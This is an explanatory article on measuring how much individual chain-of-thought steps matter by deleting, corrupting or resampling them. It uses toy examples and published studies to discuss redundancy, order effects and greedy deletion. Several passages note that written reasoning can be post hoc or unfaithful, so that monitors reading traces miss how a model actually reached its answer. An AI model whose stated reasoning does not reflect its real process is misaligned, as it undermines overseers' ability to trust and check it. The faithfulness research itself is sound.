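# Redundancy and order effects when judging reasoning steps by deleting them

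## What it means to delete a reasoning step

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on all the text before it. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question, and researchers call this text a chain of thought, or a trace. To find out how much some part of a trace matters, they often delete that part, give the model what remains, and check whether the answer changes. The test is easy to run and requires no access to the model's internals, but it can mislead. If two parts of a trace do the same job, the model can reach the same answer with only one of them, so a researcher who deletes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

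A step is the unit of text that a researcher deletes or keeps as a whole. Researchers have no agreed rule for where one step ends and the next begins. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split traces into sentences and got four steps per trace on average. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, also chose the sentence, because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to combine several pieces of reasoning. Their traces came from a model trained to reason at length and averaged 144 sentences. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut at paragraph breaks and before any sentence that opens with a word like "So", "Wait" or "Alternatively", then merged every piece shorter than 12 words into the piece before it.

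These choices affect the results. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, deleted as many steps as they could while preserving the model's answer. They could remove 51% of the trace when the steps were sentences, 46% when they were numbered steps, and 33% when they were whole paragraphs. A paragraph has to stay if even one of its sentences is needed, so deleting by paragraph leaves in unneeded sentences that could be removed individually.

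### Why researchers score steps

Written reasoning takes computing time and energy, and users have to wait for it. Zhai and colleagues looked for the shortest opening stretch of a correct trace that was enough for the model to give the right answer when made to answer immediately. Across four reasoning models and two mathematics benchmarks, between 61% and 93% of the steps came after that stretch. A score that reliably identified dispensable steps could help eliminate much of that text.

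Such a score is hard to find. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) scored each step by its entropy, a measure of how unsure the model was about each next token as it wrote the step. On 50 problems, they could prune up to 80% of the steps, lowest entropy first, without losing accuracy, whereas pruning at random reduced accuracy severely. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the same idea on six models and found that keeping either low-entropy or high-entropy sentences worked no better than choosing sentences at random. This does not simply overturn the first result, because the set-ups differ somewhat. Li and colleagues cut traces at blank lines and left a marker in place of each pruned step, while the later study removed whole sentences. But it does affect what we can conclude from the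 first result. Good accuracy after heavy deletion shows that a trace had redundant steps, but only a comparison with random deletion can show that the score identified them.

Interpretability researchers score steps for a different purpose, which is to work out how models arrive at their outputs. Every token in a long trace depends on all the earlier ones, so the computation is hard to analyze. Bogdan and colleagues propose using sentences as more manageable units, finding the few that steer the rest and studying those.

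Developers increasingly propose to oversee models by reading their traces, and hope to catch bad reasoning before it leads to bad behaviour. Jia and Mu (2026) argue in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that a trace informs a monitor only if the written reasoning constrains the answer. If the model would have given the same answer whatever the trace contained, it may have reached that answer in a different way from the one the trace describes.

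### The first tests

Lanham and colleagues developed the tests that most later work builds on. They suspected that some reasoning was post hoc, meaning that the model wrote it after the conclusion was already settled. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 reasoning traces for each question.

The truncation test cuts each trace at every sentence boundary, from the empty trace to the complete one. At each cut, the model is asked for an answer, which is compared with the answer it gave after the full trace. If the answer stops changing early, the rest of the trace was probably post hoc.

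In the corruption test, a related model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake. The original model then wrote a new continuation from that sentence and answered. One trace, for example, had correctly calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. The rewritten sentence changed this to 20% of 30%, and the model went on to get 6% and pick a wrong option. If the mistake leads the model to a different answer, the model is evidently using what it has written.

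Both tests ranked the tasks in nearly the same order. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On the three lowest-ranked tasks, all science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. The model got 96% of the easiest set right with or without a trace, so we would expect cutting the trace to have little effect there.

Jia and Mu ran a version of the corruption test on newer and much smaller models, using only traces that had originally led to a correct answer. With Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the planted error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic (the GSM8K benchmark), 22.3% on exam-style knowledge questions (MMLU) and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The type of error also differed, since the arithmetic traces received altered numbers and operators while the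 others received misleading sentences. But when Jia and Mu planted misleading sentences in the arithmetic traces too, the rate was still only 6.5%. Most of the gap seems to come from how difficult each task is for the model. Whether a trace matters therefore depends on both the model and the task, so a result from one pairing is weak evidence about another.

Lanham and colleagues acknowledged that their tests could rule out some ways for a trace to be unfaithful but could not confirm that it was faithful, because they had no independent view of the model's real reasoning process. Every deletion test has this limit. Chowdhury and Manocha describe their own aim as behavioural. Deletion shows which written steps the model needs in its context to reach an answer, but not what happened inside the model when it first wrote them.

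### The value of a set of steps

Truncation has an obvious limit as a test of single steps. It removes a step together with everything after it. *LIFT* (2025) makes this explicit by writing the truncation score of step *i* as a difference of log probabilities,

log p(a | q, r₁, …, rₙ) − log p(a | q, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁),

where q is the question, a the answer and r₁ to rₙ the steps. A large difference could come from step *i* or from any step behind it. To examine one step in the middle of a trace, or a pair of steps far apart, a researcher has to be free to keep any selection.

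Let S be any subset of the steps r₁, …, rₙ in a reasoning trace. We keep the steps in S in their original order, delete the others, and give the model the question and the remaining steps. The value function v(S) measures how well the model reaches a reference answer from this input. The full trace has value v({r₁, …, rₙ}), an empty trace has value v(∅), and a trace truncated after k steps has value v({r₁, …, rₖ}). Almost every score for a step compares v on different sets. For example, a leave-one-out score is the drop in v when only that step is deleted from the full trace.

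The definition leaves several things open, beginning with the reference answer. Zhai and colleagues count a set of steps as good enough if it leads to the correct answer. Lanham and colleagues, like Chowdhury and Manocha, instead use the answer the model gave after the full trace. The two references agree when the trace is correct. When it is incorrect, they can give opposite results, because deleting the mistaken step may bring the model closer to the correct answer and further from its original one. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, Lanham and colleagues found that writing a trace raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet the model's answers depended on the trace more than they did on any other task except AQuA. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the traces had little effect on the answers. Explaining what a model did, whether or not it was right, therefore requires using the model's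 own answer as the reference.

The scale is open too. The crudest version sets v(S) to 1 if the model gives the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, sample five answers and take the share that are correct, so v can be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. A finer version uses the log probability that the model assigns to the reference answer,

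v(S) = log p(a | q, r_S),

with r_S for the kept steps. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, work with log probabilities (averaged over the tokens of the text they are explaining), partly because the model then only has to read a text and never has to generate one. Log probability also registers a loss of confidence that leaves the top answer in place. That is a stricter standard than it may appear. When Chowdhury and Manocha required the kept steps to preserve the model's probabilities for all the candidate answers, within a small tolerance, the share of steps they could remove dropped from 46% to 34%.

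A researcher also has to get an answer from the model, usually by forcing one, which means cutting off the model's reasoning and making it answer at once. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* places the kept sentences between the markers that open and close the model's thinking, appends "Therefore, the answer is", and allows at most 64 more tokens, which leaves little room to redo a hard problem in writing. Bogdan and colleagues see a drawback in forcing answers. If the model reliably writes an indispensable step late in the trace, forced answers will be wrong at every point before it, and the earlier steps will get no credit even if they led the model to that step.

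The alternative is free continuation, where the model keeps writing from the cut and answers when it finishes. This is closer to how models normally work, but the model may write the deleted content again. Jia and Mu plant errors at the end of the cut trace. They prefer continuation to showing the model a finished trace and asking for the answer in a separate turn, because a separate turn makes the model more likely to solve the question from scratch.

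Whether a step is dispensable can also depend on which model reads the truncated trace. Zhai and colleagues first had each model read its own truncated traces, then repeated the measurements with gpt-4o-mini as the reader. For one of their four models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the dispensable share on competition mathematics fell from 91% to 31%.

The first thing to check is v(∅), the model's performance from the question alone. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) requires this check before any corruption study, because if the model does about as well without the trace as with it, we can't learn anything about the steps from the fact that damaging them has little effect. For this reason, Nikankin and colleagues keep only problems that the model fails at least four times out of five when it isn't allowed to reason. In six of Zhai and colleagues' eight combinations of model and benchmark,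 the median trace needed only its first step. But their count starts at one step, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the first step was powerful or the model could have answered with no trace at all.

### Deleting, replacing, corrupting, resampling

Strictly, deleting a step means removing it and joining the steps on either side. Some studies instead replace the removed text with a placeholder. Li and colleagues insert a marker that means "skip", and Lanham and colleagues, in a further test, replace the entire trace with rows of dots. Deletion and placeholders can affect a model differently even though both withhold the same content.

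Corruption replaces a step with a false one. Garcia, for example, swaps plus for minus or raises a number by one and leaves the rest of the wording alone. Accuracy could then fall because the true content is missing or because the false content is misleading. In resampling, the researcher cuts the trace just before a step, has the model continue from there many times (100 in Bogdan and colleagues' work), and compares the answers with those from runs that include the step. The model writes the replacement text itself, which matters because *Thought Branches* (2025) found that hand-written edits and sentences borrowed from other models had far smaller effects.

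### Two routes to one answer

A small example makes the trouble with redundancy concrete. A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each, and 5 rolls burn. How many good rolls remain? The answer is 31, and the trace has four steps:

- **A:** 3 × 12 = 36.
- **B:** 12 + 12 + 12 = 36.
- **C:** We have to subtract the 5 burnt rolls.
- **D:** This is a simple problem.

Any current model would answer this from the question alone, so v would equal 1 for every set and the example would be useless. We therefore assume an idealised reader that cannot fill gaps. It can do the final subtraction only if the trace gives both the total and the instruction to subtract. Then v(S) = 1 if S contains C and at least one of A and B, and v(S) = 0 otherwise. We deliberately left the number 31 out of every step, because a reader could copy the answer from a step that included it and ignore the others. Nikankin and colleagues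 remove what they call shortcut steps from their traces before scoring for the same reason.

| Steps kept | Steps deleted | v |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | none | 1 |
| B, C, D | A | 1 |
| A, C, D | B | 1 |
| A, B, D | C | 0 |
| A, B, C | D | 1 |
| C, D | A, B | 0 |
| A, C | B, D | 1 |
| B, C | A, D | 1 |
| A, B | C, D | 0 |
| C | A, B, D | 0 |
| none | A, B, C, D | 0 |

Real traces have this shape fairly often. In one of Chowdhury and Manocha's sample traces, the problem is to find a² + b² given that a + b = 10 and ab = 21. The trace first reaches 58 with an algebraic identity, then reaches it again by solving for the two numbers, 3 and 7. Another trace opens with a remark that the equation is simple.

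Deleting A, B or D alone leaves v at 1, so single deletions can't distinguish the three steps. D is irrelevant, because adding it to any set or removing it never changes v. A and B are redundant, because deleting either one leaves the answer intact but deleting both makes it fail. A good score should distinguish redundant steps from irrelevant ones. The full table of v would be enough to do this, but a trace of *n* steps has 2ⁿ possible sets, which is 16 here and more than 10⁴³ for a trace of 144 sentences. For long traces, researchers can evaluate v on only a tiny fraction of the sets, and whether A gets the same score as D depends on which sets they pick.

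## Leave-one-out deletion and steps that back each other up

The simplest way to score every step in a trace is to delete each one in turn while leaving all the others in place. If N is the full set of steps, the leave-one-out score of step *i* is

v(N) − v(N without *i*).

A trace of *n* steps needs only *n* + 1 evaluations of v, so a researcher can score 144 sentences with 145 evaluations.

In the baker's trace, C (the instruction to subtract) scores 1 and the other three steps score 0. A and B, the two calculations of the total, therefore get the same score as the irrelevant remark D.

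We kept the answer out of that trace, but real traces usually state it. Suppose the model adds a fifth step, E: 36 − 5 = 31. The reader can now copy 31 from E, or ignore E and work out the answer from C and either A or B.

| Step | Score without E in the trace | Score with E in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| A: 3 × 12 = 36 | 0 | 0 |
| B: 12 + 12 + 12 = 36 | 0 | 0 |
| C: subtract the 5 burnt rolls | 1 | 0 |
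| D: this is a simple problem | 0 | 0 |
| E: 36 − 5 = 31 | – | 0 |

Every step now scores 0, although the reader still can't answer from an empty trace. A and B back each other up because they are separate ways to get the same number. E backs up the others because it records their result, so when a researcher deletes C, the result is still there in E.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Leave-one-out is a version of the legal but-for test, which counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The philosopher David Lewis built his 1973 theory of causation on this kind of dependence. The test can miss a cause when something else would have produced the same outcome, and philosophers distinguish two ways this can happen.

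In overdetermination, two causes are both at work and either would have been enough. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, describes Jane and Julie, who each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Removing just one dose would not have saved Bob, so neither dose passes the but-for test. Dyrkolbotn takes it as obvious that both women caused the death, but Lewis set symmetrical cases like this aside because he had no firm intuitions about them. The equivalent in a trace is a model that draws on both A and B to settle on 36.

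In preemption, one cause produces the effect, and another would have produced it if the first had been absent. In a well-known case used by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's passes through the space where the bottle had been. The bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw. The same thing happens in a trace when a model takes 36 from A and never uses B, which it wrote only as a check. If we delete A, the model takes 36 from B instead. Both steps therefore score 0, even though the model originally used A.

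Deleting more steps doesn't distinguish these two cases. The value function v only records which sets of steps are enough for the answer, and in both cases A is enough without B and B is enough without A, so the whole table of v would be the same. Dyrkolbotn argues that we should regard a possible cause as preempted only if we have independent evidence that it was. For a trace, that evidence has to come from something other than deletion.

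One option is to change a step's content. If we leave 36 in A and change B's number to 37, an answer of 32 would show that the model followed B. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on steps where a model checks its own work. They slightly altered the numbers in the earlier steps and left the check correct. In one example, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer, so the check worked as a backup. In another, the model did not follow the check and got the answer wrong.

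They also altered individual steps while keeping the earlier steps intact, and the two tests could give quite different results for the same step. Altering a backup step should have little effect when the earlier steps are intact and a large effect when they are damaged. However, they asked for the answer immediately after the altered step, so they couldn't detect backups that the model writes later.

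### Single deletions in 1,880 traces

Zhai and colleagues ran both truncation and leave-one-out on traces from the same four models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-30B-Thinking and R1-Distill-7B, a small model trained on R1's output. They used 60 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty. Each model wrote three traces per problem, for a total of 2,520, and 1,880 of them reached the correct answer.

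Zhai and colleagues defined a trace's redundancy as 1 − *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of steps in the trace and *k* is the number in the shortest opening that was enough to produce the correct answer. In their leave-one-out test, they deleted one step at a time and called a step critical if deleting it made the answer wrong.

| Model | Benchmark | Correct traces | Mean redundancy | Critical steps |
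|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | GSM8K | 163 | 77.8% | 0 of 698 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MATH-500 | 347 | 69.0% | 62 of 743 |
| QwQ-32B | GSM8K | 172 | 92.5% | 38 of 1,240 |
| QwQ-32B | MATH-500 | 332 | 91.0% | 3 of 2,604 |
| R1-Distill-7B | GSM8K | 120 | 67.5% | 11 of 248 |
| R1-Distill-7B | MATH-500 | 261 | 61.3% | 7 of 1,416 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GSM8K | 171 | 90.6% | 76 of 856 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | MATH-500 | 314 | 90.9% | 8 of 3,744 |

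Qwen3 on GSM8K had the highest rate of critical steps, at 8.9%. Across all eight combinations, 205 of 11,549 deletions (1.8%) changed the answer. These deletions cover only some of the traces. For example, DeepSeek-R1's correct MATH-500 traces averaged about 21 steps, or roughly 7,400 in total, and the test deleted 743 of them. The prompt also told the model that one step had been removed, which may have encouraged it to fill the gap.

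Three of the four models had a lower rate of critical steps on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, although MATH-500 is harder. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to length, since each step is a smaller part of a longer trace. But if that were the only reason, the number of critical steps per trace would be about the same on both datasets. Dividing the number of deleted steps by the average trace length suggests that Qwen3 had about 1.5 critical steps per trace on GSM8K and about 0.13 on MATH-500. A likelier explanation is that longer traces restate more of their content, so more of their steps have backups.

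Zhai and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation for the redundancy. Developers train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers and usually no penalty for length. In a simplified model where a problem requires K successful moves and each attempt succeeds with probability p, Zhai and colleagues claim to prove that no policy with a finite expected length can be optimal. The proof fails because it relies on a policy that knows how many of its attempts have succeeded. Such a policy can stop once it has K successes, so it always succeeds and takes a finite average of K/p attempts. The flaw doesn't affect their measurements, which don't depend on the theorem. Rewards that ignore length do remove any reason to be brief, but the theorem does not show that they make endless reasoning optimal.

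### From each step to all the steps

More than 90% of the steps in every combination were individually dispensable. The models may still have needed more than a tenth of what they wrote, because steps that can be deleted one at a time can't always be deleted together. In the five-step baker's trace, for example, we can delete any one of the dispensable steps if we keep the rest, but we can't delete them all.

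DeepSeek-R1's GSM8K traces are the clearest case, because none of the 698 deletions changed the answer. If all the steps could be deleted together as safely as one at a time, the model would do just as well with no trace. Zhai and colleagues did not measure this, because they always kept at least the first step.

The same gap affects the truncation results. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, the average *k* was 1.0 for Qwen3 and 1.1 for QwQ, so nearly every trace was at the minimum of one step. One example problem is to find a + b, given that the domain of log x² is x < a or x > b. The trace has 86 steps, and the first is enough to give the answer, 0, but quite possibly the model could have answered from the question alone.

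Other studies have measured what models can do without a trace. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models and found that replacing the trace with filler lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 52 to 60 percentage points. On two years of AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 69 and 82 points. The traces as a whole clearly matter on these problems. Nikankin and colleagues asked five models to answer MATH-500 problems five times each without reasoning. R1-Distill-7B, which Zhai and colleagues also used, was right at least twice on 123 of 437 problems (28%). The other four models did so on 17% to 25% of problems.

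These figures suggest that the missing check explains some, but not all, of the very short openings on MATH-500. More than half of the correct traces from QwQ and Qwen3 needed only their first step, while none of the five models could solve that large a share of the problems without reasoning. The comparison is rough because the models differ and because Zhai and colleagues included only problems the model had solved, which tend to be easier. GSM8K is easier still, and these studies don't show how much of it the four models could solve with no trace.

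Nikankin and colleagues also directly compare deleting steps one at a time with deleting them together. They removed single steps, replaced them with filler, paraphrased them, or replaced the model's internal activations for them with averages taken from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these interventions meaningfully affected whether the model got the answer right, which they attribute to redundancy. Separately, they deleted every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it. On MATH-500, 29% to 58% of the correct traces, depending on the model, then no longer led reliably to the correct answer.

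Steps that state the answer probably account for many of the zeros that Zhai and colleagues found. In another of their tests, a reader who saw only the last 5% of a QwQ trace gave the correct answer every time. If the end of a trace repeats the answer in several places, deleting any one step leaves another copy. *Ceiling of a Task* supports this explanation. Models answered correctly about as often as the remaining part of the trace already stated the answer, and shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling should hurt accuracy much more if the models had to follow the argument in order. Leave-one-out on a finished trace may therefore reflect how many times the trace states its answer more than how the model found it.

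Redundant steps can also be mistaken for necessary ones. In one 45-step trace about converting between number bases, the model gave the correct answer only after reading all 45 steps. This shows that the last step was critical, but any of the earlier steps could still have a backup. Zhai and colleagues nonetheless describe the trace as efficient reasoning in which every step contributes.

### Fitting an additive model to deletions

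Wei and colleagues' AttriCoT method addresses one of these problems by scoring a step's effect on each later step as well as on the answer. It divides the question, the trace and the final answer into units, deletes one unit at a time, and runs the model once on each shortened text. Each run gives the log probability of every remaining unit, so the number of runs grows only linearly with the number of units.

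For each unit *t*, the method then fits a linear regression,

s = γ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₘzₘ,

where s is the average log probability per token of unit *t*, and zᵢ is 1 if earlier unit *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficient βᵢ is the importance of unit *i* for unit *t*. With single deletions only, the regression adds nothing to leave-one-out. The full text gives γ plus all the coefficients, and deleting unit *i* gives the same sum without βᵢ, so βᵢ is exactly the difference between the two log probabilities. (This holds for the published experiments, which used no penalty on large coefficients.)

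Scoring the links between steps helps because each step is predicted only from earlier units, so a check that the model wrote later can't hide the importance of an earlier step. If the baker's trace ran A, C, E, B, deleting A would make E harder to predict, because B would not have appeared yet. Lewis handled some cases of preemption in a similar way, by counting something as a cause if a chain of dependence connects it to the outcome. But scoring links doesn't help when both routes come before the step being predicted. In the order A, B, C, E, the model can still predict E from B after we delete A.

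Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets. They removed the highest-ranked units, up to 20% of the total, and measured how quickly the later text became less probable. On GSM8K, AttriCoT scored 3% to 19% higher than the better version of its closest competitor, the sentence-masking method from *Thought Anchors*. That method also deletes single sentences, but it measures the shift in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. AttriCoT did much better than language models asked to rank the units. It lost to the masking method only once, narrowly, for one model on a set of logic puzzles.

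A second version, AttriCoT-2x, adds as many random pair deletions as there are single deletions. Deleting a pair can reveal steps that back each other up, such as A and B in the baker's trace, but adding these deletions improved the GSM8K results by less than 1%, and on MATH-500 two of the four models did very slightly worse. One reason may be that random sampling rarely picks the right pair. A text of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, and the method samples 100 of them, so it has about a 2% chance of testing any particular pair. The evaluation could also miss an improvement, because it removes the highest-ranked units first, and two steps that back each other up may both rank too low to be removed.

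Even with every pair, a more basic problem would remain. The model is additive, so it treats deleting A as having the same effect whether or not B is present. Suppose we always keep C and compare two kinds of pair.

| Steps kept | v if either A or B is enough | v if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Best-fitting coefficients | 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B | 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B |

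The regression gives the same two coefficients whether the steps back each other up or depend on each other. Only the constant γ differs, at 0.25 for the backup pair and −0.25 for the dependent pair. For the backup pair, the fitted model predicts 1.25 with both steps, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, so each prediction is off by 0.25. Deleting pairs still helps, because A and B now score 0.5 while the irrelevant step D would still score 0. But the coefficients can't show that A and B are backups, which would require another term for the two steps together. Wei and colleagues list the limits of linear equations among their method's weaknesses, and note that a model built on Boolean functions (rules such as "A or B") could be used instead.

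Their scores also tend to be lower in longer outputs. For one model, the average absolute score fell from 0.21 on GSM8K to 0.03 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions whose traces are much longer. Scores would fall if longer traces contained more backups. They would also fall because longer traces contain more pairs of units that are far apart, and a unit's influence drops quickly over the next few steps. We can't tell from the averages how much each contributes.

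### What leave-one-out gets right

Leave-one-out is still useful if we read it as a measure of what a step provides that no other step does. Dyrkolbotn similarly defends the but-for test, arguing that it is hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, although it misses other causes.

When v is always 0 or 1, the full trace has value 1, and adding a step never lowers v, step *i* has a score of 1 exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set, meaning every set of steps that preserves the answer. If deleting *i* makes the answer fail, every smaller set without *i* fails too, so every sufficient set contains *i*. If the answer survives the deletion, the remaining steps are a sufficient set without *i*. If all the scores are 0, no single step belongs to every sufficient set, but the empty set may still be insufficient.

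Real traces don't always meet these conditions. A mistaken step can lower v, so deleting it may raise v. A deletion can also change the answer by disrupting the text, even if the missing content wasn't important. This is especially likely when v depends on a single forced answer that was already close to changing. Paraphrasing the step is a useful comparison because it changes the wording but keeps the content. If the paraphrase also changes the answer, the missing content probably doesn't explain why the deletion changed it.

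A researcher can also test whether steps that are each dispensable alone are dispensable as a group, by deleting together all the steps that scored 0. This takes one more evaluation of v. In the four-step baker's trace, it leaves only C, and the reader fails. This shows that at least some of the deleted steps were backing each other up, but not which ones. For the DeepSeek-R1 traces on GSM8K, where no single deletion changed the answer, the same test would delete the whole trace, and the model would have to answer from the question alone.

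## Greedy deletion and the order of removal

Deleting all the individually dispensable steps together can reveal that some of them back each other up, but it doesn't show how many the model can do without. Greedy deletion addresses this by removing steps one at a time and checking again after each removal. It requires a test of sufficiency, usually that the model still gives its original answer, and then works in rounds:

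1. Try deleting each remaining step on its own, and check whether the steps left over are sufficient.
2. If none of these deletions passes, stop and return the remaining steps.
3. Otherwise, permanently delete the step that passed with the least harm, and go back to 1.

Chowdhury and Manocha measure the harm of deleting a step by how much less probable the original answer becomes. For GPT-5, whose probabilities are not available, they use a substitute such as a confidence score. They break ties between steps by position in the trace.

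For a trace of T steps, the first round of greedy deletion takes T checks, the second takes T − 1, and so on, so the total is at most T(T + 1)/2. That limit is 55 checks for a trace of 10 steps and 10,440 for a trace of 144 sentences. Leave-one-out scoring would take 145 checks for the longer trace.

Scoring every step once and then deleting them in order, lowest score first, takes less computation. Zhao and colleagues did this with traces from Nemotron3-Super-120B on competition mathematics, and could delete up to half of the steps while keeping most of the model's accuracy. But the original scores go out of date as steps are deleted. In the baker's trace, A, B and D all have leave-one-out scores of 0, so this method removes both calculations of the total (A and B) before it reaches C. Greedy deletion keeps one of them because it rescores the remaining steps after each deletion, and B becomes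 necessary once A is gone.

Chowdhury and Manocha compared the methods with a target of removing 50% of the steps. The answer stayed the same in 79% of cases with greedy deletion, 70% with a single ranking and 47% with random deletion. However, the comparison favours greedy deletion, because when the greedy search stopped before reaching the target, they scored the steps that remained, which were more than the other methods could keep. This probably happened often on the science questions in GPQA, where the search removed less than 50% of the steps on average for all four models.

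### How a tie decides which step is essential

In the first round on the baker's trace, deleting A, B or D does no harm, so the three steps tie. If the search deletes the earliest tied step first, it removes A, then D, and returns {B, C}. If it deletes the latest first, it removes D, then B, and returns {A, C}. A researcher who reads the result as a list of essential steps would call B essential under the first rule and A under the second, although the two steps do the same job. The earliest-first rule also tends to delete the solution and keep the check when a model solves a problem and then checks its work.

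Log probabilities rarely tie exactly, but using them doesn't solve the problem. If steps A and B are equally useful, a small difference in wording will make one slightly less harmful to delete. The search will delete that one and then treat the other as essential.

The order can also change how many steps survive. Suppose a theatre has 12 rows of 15 seats, and a trace counts the seats in two ways:

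- **A:** The first 10 seats in every row make 12 × 10 = 120.
- **B:** The other 5 seats in every row make 12 × 5 = 60.
- **C:** The first 7 rows have 7 × 15 = 105 seats.
- **D:** The next 3 rows have 3 × 15 = 45 seats.
- **E:** The last 2 rows have 2 × 15 = 30 seats.

We assume a reader that can add but can't multiply. It gets the answer, 180, only if it has every part of one of the counts, so v(S) = 1 if S contains A and B, or if S contains C, D and E. Deleting any single step leaves at least one count complete, so every leave-one-out score is 0.

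| | Delete A first | Delete C first |
|---|---|---|
| Steps remaining | B, C, D, E | A, B, D, E |
| Steps that can still go | B | D, E |
| Final set | C, D, E | A, B |

The first deletion determines the result, and the scores give no reason to prefer one step over another. If we choose at random, we have a 3 in 5 chance of deleting a step from the longer count, which leaves only two steps. The difference can be much larger. If one route to the answer had a single step and the other had 100, deleting the single step first would leave 100 steps where one would have been enough.

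### What the theorem guarantees

Chowdhury and Manocha prove that greedy deletion always returns an irreducible set, meaning a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any single step is deleted. The search starts with a sufficient set and accepts a deletion only if the remaining set is still sufficient, so every set it reaches is sufficient. Each deletion removes one step, so the search stops after at most T deletions. It stops only when no remaining step can be deleted, so the final set is irreducible.

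In the theatre example, {A, B} and {C, D, E} are both irreducible, so the theorem can't guarantee that the result is unique or the smallest possible. Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge this, but they define a "minimal core" as the smallest sufficient set and then use the same name for the sets that greedy deletion finds. If one of these sets preserves the answer, at least the deleted share of the trace was removable, and deleting in a different order might have removed more.

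An irreducible set can even contain steps that serve no purpose. Suppose the baker's trace also includes "Add 2 rolls left over from yesterday" and then "Take those 2 away again, because the question is only about today". Deleting either sentence alone changes the answer, but deleting both does not. Greedy deletion tries deleting only one step at a time, so it keeps them both.

Software engineers ran into the same limit much earlier. *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) describes delta debugging, a method that shrinks whatever makes a program fail. In one case, it reduced 95 user actions that crashed a web browser to 3. The method guarantees that removing any single remaining part would make the failure no longer occur, but it doesn't check whether several parts could be removed together.

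Pairs like these can't occur if sufficiency is monotone, meaning that adding steps to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. In that case, a step that can't be deleted now still can't be deleted after other steps are removed, so a single pass through the steps in any order produces an irreducible set. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) uses such a pass to find input features that guarantee a classifier's prediction whatever values the other features take. The condition holds there because fixing one more feature can't undo a guarantee. The irreducible set found still depends on the order, as *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) notes for the same kind of search. For reasoning traces, sufficiency is only approximately monotone, because traces can contain mistaken steps.

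### Why some answers change anyway

Chowdhury and Manocha ran greedy deletion on traces from four models and six benchmarks. It removed 46% of the steps on average, shortening the traces from an average of 9.9 steps to 5.3, and the remaining steps led to the original answer in 86% of cases. The results varied with difficulty. GPT-5 could lose 61% of its steps on grade-school arithmetic and keep its answer 96% of the time, while the smallest model, R1-Distill-7B, could lose 34% on the AIME competition and keep its answer 77% of the time.

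According to the theorem, the answer should survive in 100% of cases, because a step is deleted only if the model still gives its full-trace answer without it. When the same test is applied to the final sets, the answer survives in 86% of cases. Chowdhury and Manocha don't explain the difference.

The most likely reason is that the test can give different results for the same set of steps. The theorem assumes a fixed result, but a model's answer can vary from run to run, and a greedy search tries many deletions, so it has many chances to find one that passes by luck. Suppose five steps remain, and deleting any one of them leaves only a 10% chance of the original answer. If the search tries all five deletions and the results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. The search would then accept a deletion it should have rejected, and a later check of the same set would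 usually fail.

Other results fit this explanation. The answer survived 93% of the time, up from 88%, when the remaining steps also had to preserve the model's probabilities for all the candidate answers, which rules out sets that only just pass. It survived less often on hard problems (69%) than on easy ones (91%), and models are probably less sure of their answers to hard problems. But the gap could also come from a difference in how Chowdhury and Manocha ran the test during the search and afterwards.

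One of their examples suggests that something else may be wrong. The problem is to find 2x given x + 5 = 12, and the search kept two of the trace's four steps. Any of these models could surely answer from the question alone, so every deletion should have passed and the search should have ended with no steps. If many of the published sets are like this one, they aren't irreducible, and the algorithm as described would have removed more than 46%.

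Unreliable tests cause the same problem in delta debugging. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, worked with simulations of elevators and a mobile robot, where the same input may cause a failure in one run and not in the next. They point out that a search relying on single runs can discard parts of the input that matter or keep parts that don't. They therefore run candidates repeatedly and compare the results statistically, repeating runs only when necessary because each one takes a lot of computation. The shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. This suggests that deletion doesn't have to lose 14% of the answers, although simulators and language models may differ.

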